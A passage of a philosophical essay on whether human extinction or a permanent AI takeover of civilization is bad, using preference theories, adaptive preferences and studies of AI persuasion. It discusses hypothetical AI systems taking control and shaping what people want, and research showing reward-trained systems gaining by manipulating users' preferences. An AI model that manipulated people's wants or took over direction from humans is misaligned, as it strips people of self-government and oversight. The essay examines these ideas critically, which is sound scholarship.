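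Parfit describes two principles that would permit the choice. According to the Narrow Telic Principle, one outcome can't be worse than another if it would be worse for no one. According to the Narrow Deontic Principle, an act can't be wrong if it would be worse for no one. He thinks both are deeply mistaken, given what our successors could achieve over the next million or billion years. But he grants that they aren't obviously mistaken, since we may doubt that anything can be bad if it is bad for no one.

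### People who never exist

Parfit's argument against the principles starts from a much smaller choice. Clare knows that any child she conceives now will have a disease that kills at forty, though the child's life will probably be well worth living. If she waits two months, she will conceive a different child, who will live to eighty. Most people think she ought to wait. Yet conceiving now would not be worse for anyone, because the child who dies at forty would otherwise never have existed. Boonin agrees with Parfit that an outcome can be worse even if it is worse for no one, but denies that it can be wrong to bring about such an outcome.

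An individualist can accept Parfit's judgement about Clare without becoming a holist. Parfit came to think that existing can be good for people even though never existing would not have been worse for them. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) use this idea to argue that future people could have a claim to exist. On this wider view, the thousand-year people's choice is bad because it prevents a vast number of lives that would have been good for the people living them.

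Roberts (2025) resists this conclusion in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* The paper discusses the philosopher Jonathan Glover's imagined pill, which gives everyone the best life they could have but makes them infertile. In Roberts's numbers, if many people refuse the pill, everyone now alive has a welfare of 8 and many later people have 10. If everyone takes it, those now alive have 10 and nobody comes after them. Jeff McMahan thinks that taking the pill makes things worse, and that the explanation of why it does must mention the people who could have had good lives.

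Roberts agrees that possible people matter for their own sakes, and even that they lose something by never existing. But Roberts thinks a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. On this view, parents don't have to have children, but if they do, they should make things better for them rather than worse. It also follows that extinction, other things being equal, makes things neither better nor worse.

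The wider view doesn't save the preference account, whoever is right about the pill. People who never exist have no preferences to frustrate. The wider view also can't explain what is lost in the comfortable future, since that future need not lack any good lives.

### What the dead gave up

The individualist might point out that many people who have died hoped humanity would last, and that its end may be bad for them if posthumous harm is possible. But the living should decide whether to have children, so the wishes of the dead seem a poor objection to a generation that doesn't want any.

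Kaczmarek and Beard (2019), in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, appeal to what the dead gave up rather than what they hoped for. They argue that even a unanimous decision to end humanity would wrong forebears who sacrificed "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity, because it would make those sacrifices less worthwhile. In their main example, Michael gives part of his liver to Jeff, a dying stranger, shortening his own life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis within four months. Jeff seems to have wronged Michael, even though his drinking takes nothing more from Michael.

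They call their principle the Unfinished Business Account. Suppose someone makes a great sacrifice, beyond what duty requires, because she reasonably believes it will let others achieve a greater good. If those others then fail to promote that good, they wrong her.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns makes two criticisms in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021). First, it isn't clear what realizing the benefits of a sacrifice involves, or why failing to do so betrays anyone. Suppose you give your neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will start a college fund for their children, and they remodel their kitchen instead. They haven't betrayed your trust, because they never agreed to your plan. We made no agreement with our ancestors either. Second, the argument assumes, without support, that people benefit from coming into existence.

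Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, answer that the neighbours do betray your trust but may be justified, because giving up the kitchen would be a sacrifice of their own. They also argue that how worthwhile a sacrifice is comes in degrees. It can always become more worthwhile, and whether we have a duty to make it so depends partly on how much we would have to give up.

In reply to the second criticism, they point out that most people think creating a miserable life harms the person who lives it, and say it would be ad hoc to deny that creating a happy life can be a benefit. They add that many people are grateful to Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who refused to treat a false alarm as an American missile attack, although without him they might never have been born. Neither argument is decisive. Roberts would treat the two lives differently because the miserable child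 exists to suffer the loss, while the happy child who is never conceived does not. And somebody born in 1995 can admire Petrov, or thank him on her parents' behalf, without thinking that he benefited her.

Parfit's case is harder for the account to explain than ordinary extinction. Kaczmarek and Beard accept that nobody can oblige another person to make a greater sacrifice than they made themselves. A soldier who died at twenty gave up perhaps sixty years. Someone who turns down a thousand-year life to have children gives up more than nine hundred, so by that standard the dead can't require it of her. It also isn't obvious that the people who live a thousand years have wasted what the soldier gave them, since they enjoy it for so long.

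Even where the account succeeds, it relies on moral reasons rather than preferences. Kaczmarek and Beard say that people who leave business for others expect those others to respond to moral reasons, not to their benefactors' "wishes, dreams and hopes". Jeff wrongs Michael because he throws away something good, and the thousand-year people throw away something good only if humanity's future could have held more good. Kaczmarek and Beard would say it could, because later people's lives could be wonderful. So their account adds a reason to secure that good, but doesn't explain why it is good.

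### Humanity, science and reason

Holists give several answers to what is lost when humanity ends. For Frick, it is humanity itself, which he thinks is valuable for its own sake. He means more than biological survival. He imagines a world in which every generation vanishes without trace before the next is born, so the species continues but without history, traditions or ties between parents and children. In Parfit's case, all three last for a thousand years and then stop.

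*Why Prevent Human Extinction?* tests views like Frick's on a series of possible futures. In the first, everyone's life is slightly too bad to be worth living. We then replace these lives, one at a time, with lives barely worth living, until we have replaced them all. The first future is presumably worse than extinction and the last one better. If only welfare matters, the futures become better than extinction when the good lives begin to outweigh the bad. If humanity has some further value, this happens earlier, so a future with more bad in it than good could still be better than extinction. Fanciullo finds this implausible, and thinks holists can avoid it only by placing arbitrary limits on when humanity has its further value.

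A holist might accept the result when the balance is only slightly negative, since such a future could still contain much music and science. Or humanity's value might depend on some condition, such as people's lives going well. *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025) finds that conditional views have advantages over unconditional ones but still face a challenge. The problem doesn't affect Parfit's case much, because the lives prevented there would probably have been good.

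Knutzen's "Unfinished Business", which takes a different view from Kaczmarek and Beard's, separates the value of keeping something going from the value of making progress towards a goal. Art is worth continuing even though it can never be completed. Science has a goal, the systematic understanding of nature, and Knutzen thinks it would be a loss to stop before we get as near to it as we can. So it matters what the thousand-year people do with their time. If they took science as far as it can go, Knutzen would have much less to regret, but Frick would have just as much.

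Extinction might also be bad because it ends rational activity. In *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?*, Clifton considers this view because a sum of happiness can't explain why losing a utopia would be terrible and losing a dystopia would not, since a big enough dystopia might contain more happiness overall. But Clifton concludes that the rational-activity view faces even stronger versions of the objections to utilitarianism. Many people say that we have reason to make people happy but not to create happy people, and they can say the same about making people rational.

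The table compares Parfit's case with one in which everybody freely agrees to hand control of civilization to AI systems for good.

| What might be lost | All agree to be the last | All agree to hand over control |
|---|---|---|
| What living people want | Nothing | Nothing |
| The worth of past sacrifices | Something, though probably not enough to create a duty | Something, if people made the sacrifices for self-government, as Edith did |
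| Good lives for later people | A vast number | Nothing |
| Progress on shared projects | Whatever they leave unfinished | Nothing, unless humans must do the work |
| Humanity's own value | A great deal | Nothing, unless self-direction is part of that value |

### Wanting it because it matters

Suppose that one woman in Parfit's generation disagrees with the rest and tells them that the end of human history would be a catastrophe. The others note that her preference is strong and record that the outcome will be bad for her. She would think they had missed her point, because they treated a claim about humanity as a fact about her.

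This is the most basic objection to the individualist's proposal. People who want humanity to flourish usually want it because they think it matters, not the other way round. Nagel made a similar point about the betrayed man. A thirsty person would be almost as glad to lose the thirst as to get a drink, but the dissenter would take no comfort in losing her wish for humanity to last. If humanity's future were valuable only because it satisfied such wishes, removing them beforehand would prevent the loss as well as anything else could.

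Sagoff makes a related charge against economists who put a price on wild places. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), he describes asking students about Disney's plan for a ski resort in Mineral King, a wilderness valley in California. Few of them wanted to visit the valley as it was, and many would have enjoyed the resort, but almost all of them thought it would be wrong to build it. Sagoff argues that treating this opposition as one more preference, with a price, would be a category mistake, because the students were stating a belief about what their country ought to do. A belief can be true or false, so the proper response is to ask for the reasons behind it. The amount the believer would pay is as irrelevant as the amount a scientist would pay for a theory about the age of the universe to be true.

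Sagoff's charge is too broad if it means that convictions aren't preferences, because the dissenter both believes that history ought to continue and wants it to. The charge is also weaker against a survey like the one Alaska commissioned, which asked people how they would vote, because voting is one way citizens act on their convictions. It applies most clearly to the welfare version, which counts the dissenter's judgement about humanity as a possible loss to her.

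### A dilemma about informed wishes

Many preference theorists count only informed preferences, the ones people would have if they knew the relevant facts and thought clearly, and this restriction makes the objection stronger.

1. Most people who want humanity to continue want it because they believe its continuing is valuable in itself.
2. If holism is false, so is that belief. People who realized this might stop wanting humanity to continue, and a wish that wouldn't survive better information doesn't count.
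3. If holism is true, the end of humanity is a loss whether or not anybody wants to prevent it, so we don't need the wish to explain the loss.

The second step is the one that threatens individualists, because they think holism is false. They ask us to count wishes that, on their own theory, rest largely on a mistake. If they convinced everyone that holism is false, many of those wishes might disappear, along with much of the badness that individualists set out to explain.

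The first step can be challenged, because people have other reasons for wanting humanity to last. Some of Coleman and colleagues' participants may have been thinking of duties to future generations, which don't presuppose that humanity has a value of its own. But the same difficulty applies to the wish to fulfil these duties. If the duties exist, they don't depend on anyone having that wish, and if they don't exist, the wish rests on another mistake.

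Much also depends on what "informed" means. Brandt, who devised the roller-coaster case, asked what people would want after repeatedly and vividly considering the relevant facts, with value judgements left out. People wouldn't learn from this that holism is false, since that is a value judgement, so their wish could survive. But the theory would then discard wishes based on mistakes about chemistry while keeping those based on mistakes about ethics. There may be a practical excuse for this, since philosophers, unlike chemists, usually can't settle their disagreements. It is harder to see why that difference should affect how well someone's life goes.

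The dilemma also assumes that there is a truth about holism to discover. Some philosophers think that judging something valuable is just a way of caring about it, and so can't be a mistake about the facts. If they are right, the second step fails. But the individualist could then say only that holists care about different things, and no longer that they are wrong about the facts of value.

### Mistaken but still frustrated

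One reply is that we can give weight to a wish without sharing the belief behind it. Suppose a devout man wants to be buried in a certain churchyard because he believes the ground there is holy. An atheist can deny that any ground is holy and still think burying the man elsewhere would be bad for him.

Harvard law professors Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell take this approach to justice in *Fairness versus Welfare* (2002). They argue that officials should judge laws only by how they affect people's well-being and give fairness no weight of its own. But they add that some people have a taste for fairness, and satisfying it makes them better off, much as satisfying a taste for art or wine does. In their view, officials should therefore count this taste according to how strong it actually is, regardless of what philosophers say about fairness.

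An individualist could treat concern for humanity in the same way. This avoids the dilemma, but only if the individualist counts preferences as they are or leaves questions of value out of the test for whether preferences are informed. The colonial official's faith in empire would then qualify as easily as Edith's belief in self-government, and the individualist would need another reason to treat them differently, such as the filter based on rights.

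The comparison with wine also shows how limited this reply is. Wine wouldn't matter if nobody liked it, but hardly anyone who cares about humanity thinks the same is true of humanity. Kaplow and Shavell's approach can show that extinction would be bad for people who have a taste for human survival, but not that this is why those people were worried about it. In Parfit's case, where nobody has that taste, the approach implies that nothing is wrong.

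### Attachment

Some wishes about humanity may not rest on any belief about its value. A father can want his own children to thrive more than other people's without thinking that his are more valuable, and he would find it absurd to tell his neighbours to prefer his children to their own. Some opponents of replacing humanity with AI successors say much the same about their species. They admit they would struggle to prove that a universe of human beings is better than a universe of happier machines, but they want their own kind to continue and expect that most other people do too.

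Philosophers have held similar views. Jonathan Bennett, whom Knutzen quotes, thought it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon, but regarded this as a personal preference with no principle behind it. Lenman (2002) argues in *On becoming extinct* that it doesn't matter exactly when humanity disappears, at least from an impersonal point of view, though people can reasonably want successors who will inherit what they value.

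This is the best of the replies. Such wishes never depended on holism, so proving it false wouldn't change them. Someone might object that we shouldn't always indulge natural feelings, since many people have an urge to hurt their rivals and try to suppress it. That is a reason to examine an attachment before acting on it, but a fondness for one's own species can survive examination, especially if it doesn't involve treating other minds badly.

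Attachment may also explain why Parfit's case is troubling. A woman who loves her native language, which few people still speak, might read a story set in the future in which its last speakers cheerfully give it up for a more useful one. Nobody in the story minds, but she finds it sad because she judges their choice with the love she has now. Readers of Parfit's case may be doing the same. If so, their own strong attachment would explain why they feel that the loss doesn't depend on what anyone in the story wants, and that feeling is poor evidence for holism.

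A holist could answer that the woman also thinks her language has words and poems worth keeping, and that her love might not last if she came to believe it had none. Attachments may not begin with a judgement that something is valuable, but they usually come to include one. According to *Why Prevent Human Extinction?*, Scheffler thinks our reasons to care about future generations come both from our attachments and from the value of humanity itself. Nobody knows how many people would still care about humanity's survival if they were sure that the only reasons to care came from their attachments.

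Explaining why readers are troubled doesn't show that the outcome is bad for anyone in the story. But if the story is about our own future, its readers will be among the dead when humanity ends. The individualist can then say that the ending is bad for those readers because it frustrates their attachment to humanity, provided that the wishes of the dead count and that this wish isn't too concerned with other people's lives.

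### Projects that need other people

Finally, people may want humanity to continue because their own projects depend on it, as the cancer researcher's does. She can want this without believing that humanity is valuable as a whole.

Knutzen compares a long project like science to a relay race that lasts several lifetimes. Only the last runner crosses the finish line, but everyone who ran shares the win, so an early runner has a personal stake in what happens after her death. Knutzen warns against making too much of this stake, however. Someone who can't contribute to science may still hope it succeeds, and it would be "strangely narcissistic" to care about humanity's achievements mainly because of one's own tiny part in them.

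Knutzen points out that there is no reason to finish a worthless project just because it is under way, so individualists still have to explain what makes a project worthwhile. The cancer researcher can say that her work is good for patients, and an individualist can accept that answer. Someone who studies distant galaxies will find it harder to say whom her work is good for. If she says that understanding the universe is valuable for its own sake, she is appealing to a value that individualists don't recognize.

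In Parfit's case there may be few such people. The deep-sea scientist's survey takes three hundred years, so she would live to finish it herself.

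## A population that comes to like being governed by AI

Parfit's thousand-year people were content for humanity to end with them, though nobody had tried to make them content. But people can also become content with an outcome because they live in it. Suppose AI systems permanently take over the direction of civilization and everyone fares well from then on. Ruth was an adult when it happened, and she never stopped wanting humans to be in charge. Her son Daniel doesn't care who directs civilization. Daniel's daughter Maya has read about human government and much prefers being governed by AI. Each is typical of their generation.

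An individualist who measures the loss by what people want has to decide whose wants to use.

### Four rules and four verdicts

Suppose the three generations are the same size. AI direction lowers welfare by 3 units for each member of Ruth's generation, doesn't change it for Daniel's, and raises it by 2 units for each member of Maya's. The table compares AI direction with human direction under four simple rules.

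| Whose preferences count | AI direction is |
|---|---|
| People who were adults at the takeover | Worse, by 3 |
| People alive once everyone has got used to it | Better, by 2 |
| Everybody | Worse, by 1 |
| Only preferences that all three generations share | Neither better nor worse, because there are none |

The first rule protects Ruth, but it would also have let Europeans who believed in the divine right of kings decide whether democracy was an improvement. The rule that counts only people who have got used to a change has the opposite fault, because a government could always satisfy it by indoctrinating children thoroughly enough.

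If we count everybody, which sounds fairer, the verdict depends on how long the arrangement lasts. One more generation like Maya's would turn a loss of 1 into a gain of 1. (If we counted votes instead of welfare, as the respect version does, Ruth's generation and Maya's would tie.) If only shared preferences count, a single indifferent generation can keep a wish that people held for centuries from counting. If a preference is stable when its holder keeps it for life, then Ruth's and Maya's are both stable, and we would be back to adding everybody up.

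Perhaps we don't need to choose between these rules, because something is wrong with Maya's preference.

### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster calls this an adaptive preference, one that people form or change because of the options they have. A utilitarian would find no welfare loss in keeping the fox away from the grapes, since the fox doesn't want them. But the fox thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so Elster concludes that the fox's preferences can't easily justify keeping them from him.

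Maya isn't quite like the fox, because she didn't start out wanting self-government and then stop wanting it. But Elster's point covers preferences that people form under a restriction as well as those they change because of one. If she likes AI government because it is the only kind available, her liking it can't do much to justify making it the only kind.

Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty and to the position of women. Ingrid Robeyns traces this history in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. Sen observed that feasibility affects "what we dare to desire and what we are pained not to get". Someone who is hungry, ill and homeless can still have most of her desires satisfied if she has learned to want very little. Sen therefore judged how well people are doing by what they are able to do and be, rather than by their happiness or satisfied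 desires.

Nussbaum (2001) says in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy. Her list of central human capabilities includes many things that people have often preferred not to grant to women. If women who have never been allowed to own land say they don't want it, that isn't a good reason to keep the law.

It is unclear how common such adaptation is. According to Robeyns, Tania Burchardt used a study of people born in Britain in 1970 and found that their aspirations depended on their social background. She also found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who could stay in education did so. David Clark, reviewing work on poor countries, found only limited support for the idea that preferences adapt in this way. Outsiders can easily mistake a hard trade-off for an adapted preference. For example,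 a woman may give up schooling because her family needs the wages and still want it as much as ever.

### Testing Maya's preference

Philosophers have proposed several tests for telling when adaptation discredits a preference. Serene Khader's test looks mainly at what the preference is for. As Robeyns quotes it, a preference is adaptive in the troubling sense if it meets three conditions:

1. It is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
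2. The person formed it in conditions that did not favour her basic flourishing.
3. We don't think she would have formed it in conditions that did.

This works well for a woman who goes hungry so that her husband can overeat. But Maya is healthy, secure and free to live as she likes, so her preference meets the first condition only if basic flourishing includes a say in the direction of civilization. Nussbaum might well think it does, since her list includes political participation. Individualists, however, turned to preferences to avoid having to decide what basic flourishing includes.

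According to Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, David Enoch holds that choices lack autonomy if they rest on preferences that a person formed under conditions that violated her rights. A teenager who turns from music to philosophy after learning that she has talent only for philosophy has adapted without anyone wronging her, while the self-starving woman has adapted to a society that wrongs her.

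Pettigrew doubts that injustice always taints the preferences it produces. A gay man who values self-sufficiency may find that he can't fight persecution alone, grudgingly join a group of activists, and come to value working with them more than he valued acting alone. Oppression caused this preference, but it seems as much his own as any other.

Pettigrew's other objection applies almost exactly to Maya. A system could produce exactly the preferences it then satisfies. Whether that system is oppressive depends partly on whether its subjects' satisfied preferences are tainted, but on Enoch's test, whether they are tainted depends on whether the system is oppressive. Pettigrew worries that there may be no answer, rather than one that is hard to discover.

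The takeover wronged Ruth, whatever Maya thinks of it, but this doesn't break the circle, because Enoch's test is whether the conditions violated the rights of the person who has the preference. So the question is whether Maya was entitled to a say of her own. If she was, as Jefferson's objection to binding later people suggests, her preference is suspect. But then her entitlement explains what is wrong, rather than her preferences.

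A third approach lets people judge their own adapted preferences. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that adaptation undermines autonomy when it works by covert influence, that is, when the real explanation of a preference has to stay hidden from the person who has it. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that this doesn't make such preferences defective. Someone might learn what really caused her taste for ice cream and go on liking it. Bruckner holds that an adapted preference can be perfectly rational if the person would endorse it after reflecting on what it is for and how she came to have it.

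This defence has considerable merit. Nearly everyone has adapted their preferences to a limited set of options, and most of us are better off for having given up unrealistic ambitions, such as becoming a concert pianist. If we ignored every adapted preference, we would have few preferences left to count.

Ruth's preference might not survive either. She grew up when only humans could direct civilization, and may have come to value human government for that reason. Maya can say that she and her grandmother each like what they were brought up with. If Maya knows this and still prefers AI direction, she passes Bruckner's test.

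But passing may not be worth much, because a sufficiently thorough upbringing could shape the standards by which Maya reflects as well as her first opinions. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) gives the example of a man who is dead set against adopting a child. His government wears him down with subliminal messages and emotional blackmail until he adopts. He comes to love the child so much that he is glad of what the government did when he learns about it. He passes the "as judged by themselves" test, which Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed for deciding when it is acceptable to influence people's choices, yet the government surely didn't respect his autonomy.

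If we ask instead whether he would have endorsed the change beforehand, many people who were never manipulated would fail the same test. Having children, for example, changes what parents want in ways they wouldn't have endorsed earlier. The test also can't be applied to Maya, because she had no earlier self to ask.

### The happy slave

*When Autonomy Breaks* compares people who let an AI system decide everything for them with the "happy slaves" of pro-slavery writing. In 1857 George Fitzhugh claimed that the slaves of the American South were the happiest people in the world. A year later the South Carolina politician James Henry Hammond called them content and "unaspiring". If these reports had been true and satisfied preferences were all that mattered, it is hard to see what the slaves could have complained about.

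The reports that slaves were content weren't true. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, explained that "slaves sing most when they are most unhappy". That is good reason to distrust accounts of contentment from anyone who profits by them. AI systems that directed civilization would probably also run its opinion surveys, so people outside the comfortable future should be slow to believe that everyone in it is happy.

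Joshua Krook, who wrote the paper, goes further and says that people deprived of their freedom can't be truly happy. That claim is less helpful, because it makes the wrong of slavery depend on how slaves felt. Even if a slave were truly happy, his owner would have no right to keep him.

An individualist can explain this without mentioning what the slave wanted. His owner could beat him or sell his children, and he had no power to build a life of his own, so he suffered both domination and incapacitation. Maya, by stipulation, suffers neither. The comparison shows that contentment can't excuse every arrangement, but anyone who thinks AI direction needs excusing has to find another reason for thinking so.

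### Changing the wish instead of the world

Even if nothing discredits Maya's preference, satisfying it may not make up for frustrating Ruth's. We can give people what they want either by bringing it about or by making them want something easier to achieve.

The philosopher Richard Arneson, who is happily married to Sam and devoted to friends, family, philosophy and mountain biking, imagined a pill that would remove all these attachments at once. It would leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television, which would be very easy to satisfy. In *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, St. Jules replaces these desires with a passion for reading about science, so that nobody can object to the new pastime, and adds that the pill would increase lifetime well-being on every subjective measure, including satisfied preferences. If those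 measures determine what makes a life better, Arneson should take the pill.

St. Jules thinks the pill could be worse for Arneson if Arneson would rather honour his present attachments. If he refuses the pill, the new desires will never exist, so he isn't misjudging his own good by neglecting what he will want later, as people often do. A rule against drugging people without their consent isn't enough. If the pill really were better for him, it would be odd to have a reason to stop someone else from slipping it into his coffee.

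The essay's solution is to favour satisfying preferences but remain neutral about creating new preferences that are satisfied. St. Jules calls such views preference-affecting, by analogy with person-affecting views, which are neutral about creating happy people. One version counts only preferences that exist now, and another counts only those that will exist whatever we choose.

On either version, producing people who like a takeover can't justify it. When a company or a government is deciding whether to put AI systems in charge, Ruth's wish already exists, but Maya's doesn't yet. Maya's contentment would exist only because of the takeover, so it can't offset Ruth's loss. Teaching children to like the result wouldn't change this, nor would counting more generations like Maya's.

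This protection is limited, because once Maya is alive, her preference counts too. If a movement then tried to restore human government, she would oppose it. So a view that counts only existing preferences can imply that a takeover would be wrong and, once it has happened, that undoing it would also be wrong. That is consistent and may be right, but it gives people who want control a strong incentive to act quickly.

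Another drawback of such views is that they give nobody a reason to teach a child to love music just so that the child will have that love and satisfy it. St. Jules also expects these views to give less weight to preventing extinction, because they don't count the good lives that would never be lived. An individualist who adopts one to protect Ruth therefore has to give up the most popular individualist explanation of why extinction is bad. One compromise counts newly created satisfactions only if they exceed some threshold, but St. Jules rejects it because it still imposes on people a standard they don't share.

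The shortcut is most tempting for theorists who, like Lukas, think that what is good for someone is the combination of wanting a thing and getting it. We can produce that combination by changing either what the person gets or what they want. In *Preferences and Prudential Reasons*, Dorsey (2018) argues that a preference theorist can instead hold that the preferred thing itself is good for the person, and that the preference only makes it good. Faith, who wants to be an astronaut, then has a reason to become one, but no matching reason to take a pill that makes her prefer something else.

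In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) describes a case that suggests the opposite. Suppose Maya's cousin Leo would prefer human government whether humans or AI governed him, but AI government has made him easier to please. The table uses Bykvist's numbers to show how much he would like (positive) or dislike (negative) each life.

| | His life under human direction | His life under AI direction |
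|---|---|---|
| How he feels if humans direct civilization | 0 | −2 |
| How he feels if AI systems direct civilization | 8 | 6 |

In both rows Leo prefers the life under human direction, so if preferences determine what is better for him, that life is better. But he would be lukewarm about that life while living it (0), and he would like the life under AI direction while living it (6). If a life is good for someone when he likes it while living it, only the life under AI direction is good for him, so the other can't be better, and the two principles contradict each other.

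Bykvist keeps the second principle and gives up the first. On this view, a life should be judged by how you feel about it while you are leading it, not by how you would have felt about it from another life. This is sensible advice for someone choosing, in one of Bykvist's examples, between Oxford and a career as a folk fiddler in Sweden. But in Leo's case, whoever made him easier to please would benefit from it. Bykvist assumes that we have already excluded preferences that aren't autonomous, which might exclude Leo's cheerfulness. To decide whether it does, we would need one of the tests left unsettled in Maya's case.

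### What AI systems already change

The story of the three generations matters only if AI systems can influence what people want. There is good evidence that they can change opinions, at least for a while. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Most talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. The most persuasive setup moved people by about 16 points on average, and those who had initially disagreed by about 26. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, roughly two-fifths of the effect remained.

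Special training and instructions increased the models' persuasiveness more than giving them personal information about the listener did. They worked mainly by getting the models to make more factual claims, and the more persuasive models also made more false ones. That matters for Bruckner's test, because someone who changed her mind because of an invented statistic might not endorse the change if she learned it was invented.

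Opinions about candidates are harder to change, at least in the United States. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk with a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters by 1.5. Similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland produced shifts of around 10 points.

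Participants in such experiments talk to a chatbot because researchers pay them to. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues studied real use of X in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). For seven weeks in 2023, they assigned nearly 5,000 American users to either a chronological feed or one selected by an algorithm. People who switched to the algorithm used X more and became more conservative on several current issues, though the party they identified with didn't measurably change. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction, apparently because people kept following accounts it had led them to.

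Only one of these studies comes close to measuring wants. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly a chatbot sought a personal relationship with its users. About 3,500 people took part in trials lasting up to a month. With repeated use, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less, but became more attached to them and more inclined to look for AI companionship in future, and they were no better off psychologically. It would be hard to explain what was wrong with this using a theory that counts satisfied wants regardless of their origin.

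None of this shows that chatbots can change what people want for humanity. A chatbot that moves someone 16 points on a tax policy question may still fail to talk Ruth out of a conviction she has held all her life, and nobody seems to have tried to shift people's wishes about who should direct civilization. People also hear from many chatbots and many other people, whose influences partly cancel out.

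Maya, however, came to her preference without anyone changing her mind. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to take over much of the production of culture, and a child who grows up with their stories, lessons and companionship could form her preferences as naturally as Ruth formed hers. An experiment that compares people before and after a conversation can't measure this kind of influence.

### Rewarding a system for satisfied people

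AI systems could shape people's wants without any developer intending it. Developers commonly train these systems by reinforcement learning, which gives each action a numerical reward and makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. If the reward measures how satisfied people are, it can rise because the system serves them better or because they have become easier to satisfy.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate this with Bob, who at first never wants to see conspiracy theories. At each step a system can show him some or do nothing. The first exposure earns a reward of −100, because Bob hates it, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and every later exposure earns 100. After *n* exposures the total reward is −100 + 100 × (*n* − 1), which is zero at the second exposure and positive from the third onward.

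The same thing can happen outside Bob's case. For a simple class of models in which a person can change once and never change back, Carroll and colleagues prove that the best policy is to change the person if the changed person yields a higher average reward and the system plans far enough ahead. Shortening the planning period removes some of these incentives but creates others. For example, a system that looks only one step ahead may serve clickbait, which gets attention now but loses trust later. A system that directed civilization could hardly do its job without planning far ahead.

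Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for whose wants should set the reward, and several of them resemble the rules for Ruth and Maya:

- **Wants at the start:** the system can lock them in, even if the person would have outgrown them. It can also make people miserable. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one, and a system that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him at it.
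- **Wants at the end:** the system can produce whatever wants are easiest to satisfy, because nobody's earlier objections count.
- **Wants at each moment:** this is the rule that turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist.
- **Wants people would have had without the system:** this removes some incentives to influence people, but it also gives up on helping them improve their wants. In Maya's world, nobody could say what people would have wanted without AI systems.

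The most cautious rule lets a system act only if every possible version of the person would find the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing. Ruth's objection would then rule out a takeover, but Maya's would rule out helping to restore human government, so the rule protects whatever arrangement already exists. In many of the cases that Carroll and colleagues consider, including Bob's, it forbids the system from acting at all.

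They also point out that we can't tell from the numbers whether the influence is bad. The same rewards could describe a pupil who hates the violin for a year and then loves it. To say that the teacher did well and the system did badly, we need a view about which ways of changing people are legitimate, and we can't get that view by adding up how satisfied people are.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) concludes that developers shouldn't make AI systems aim at people's preferences. Asking what people would want if they were better informed helps when they have changed their minds by learning something, but not when their values have drifted or they have adapted to an oppressive or addictive environment, because their new preferences are then no better informed than the old. Adding up what someone wants at different times requires deciding how much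 weight to give each time.

Instead, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a system should follow standards suited to its role, which everyone with a stake should negotiate. A good assistant, for example, doesn't make its work easier by lowering its employer's expectations. Such standards could require a system that runs schools to teach children how humans used to govern themselves and let them form their own opinions of it, even if that made them harder to please.

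Such a standard would help Ruth more than any of the four rules, because it could restrain the systems before anyone's wishes had changed. But Maya couldn't help negotiate it before she was born, and by the time she could, she might see no need for it.
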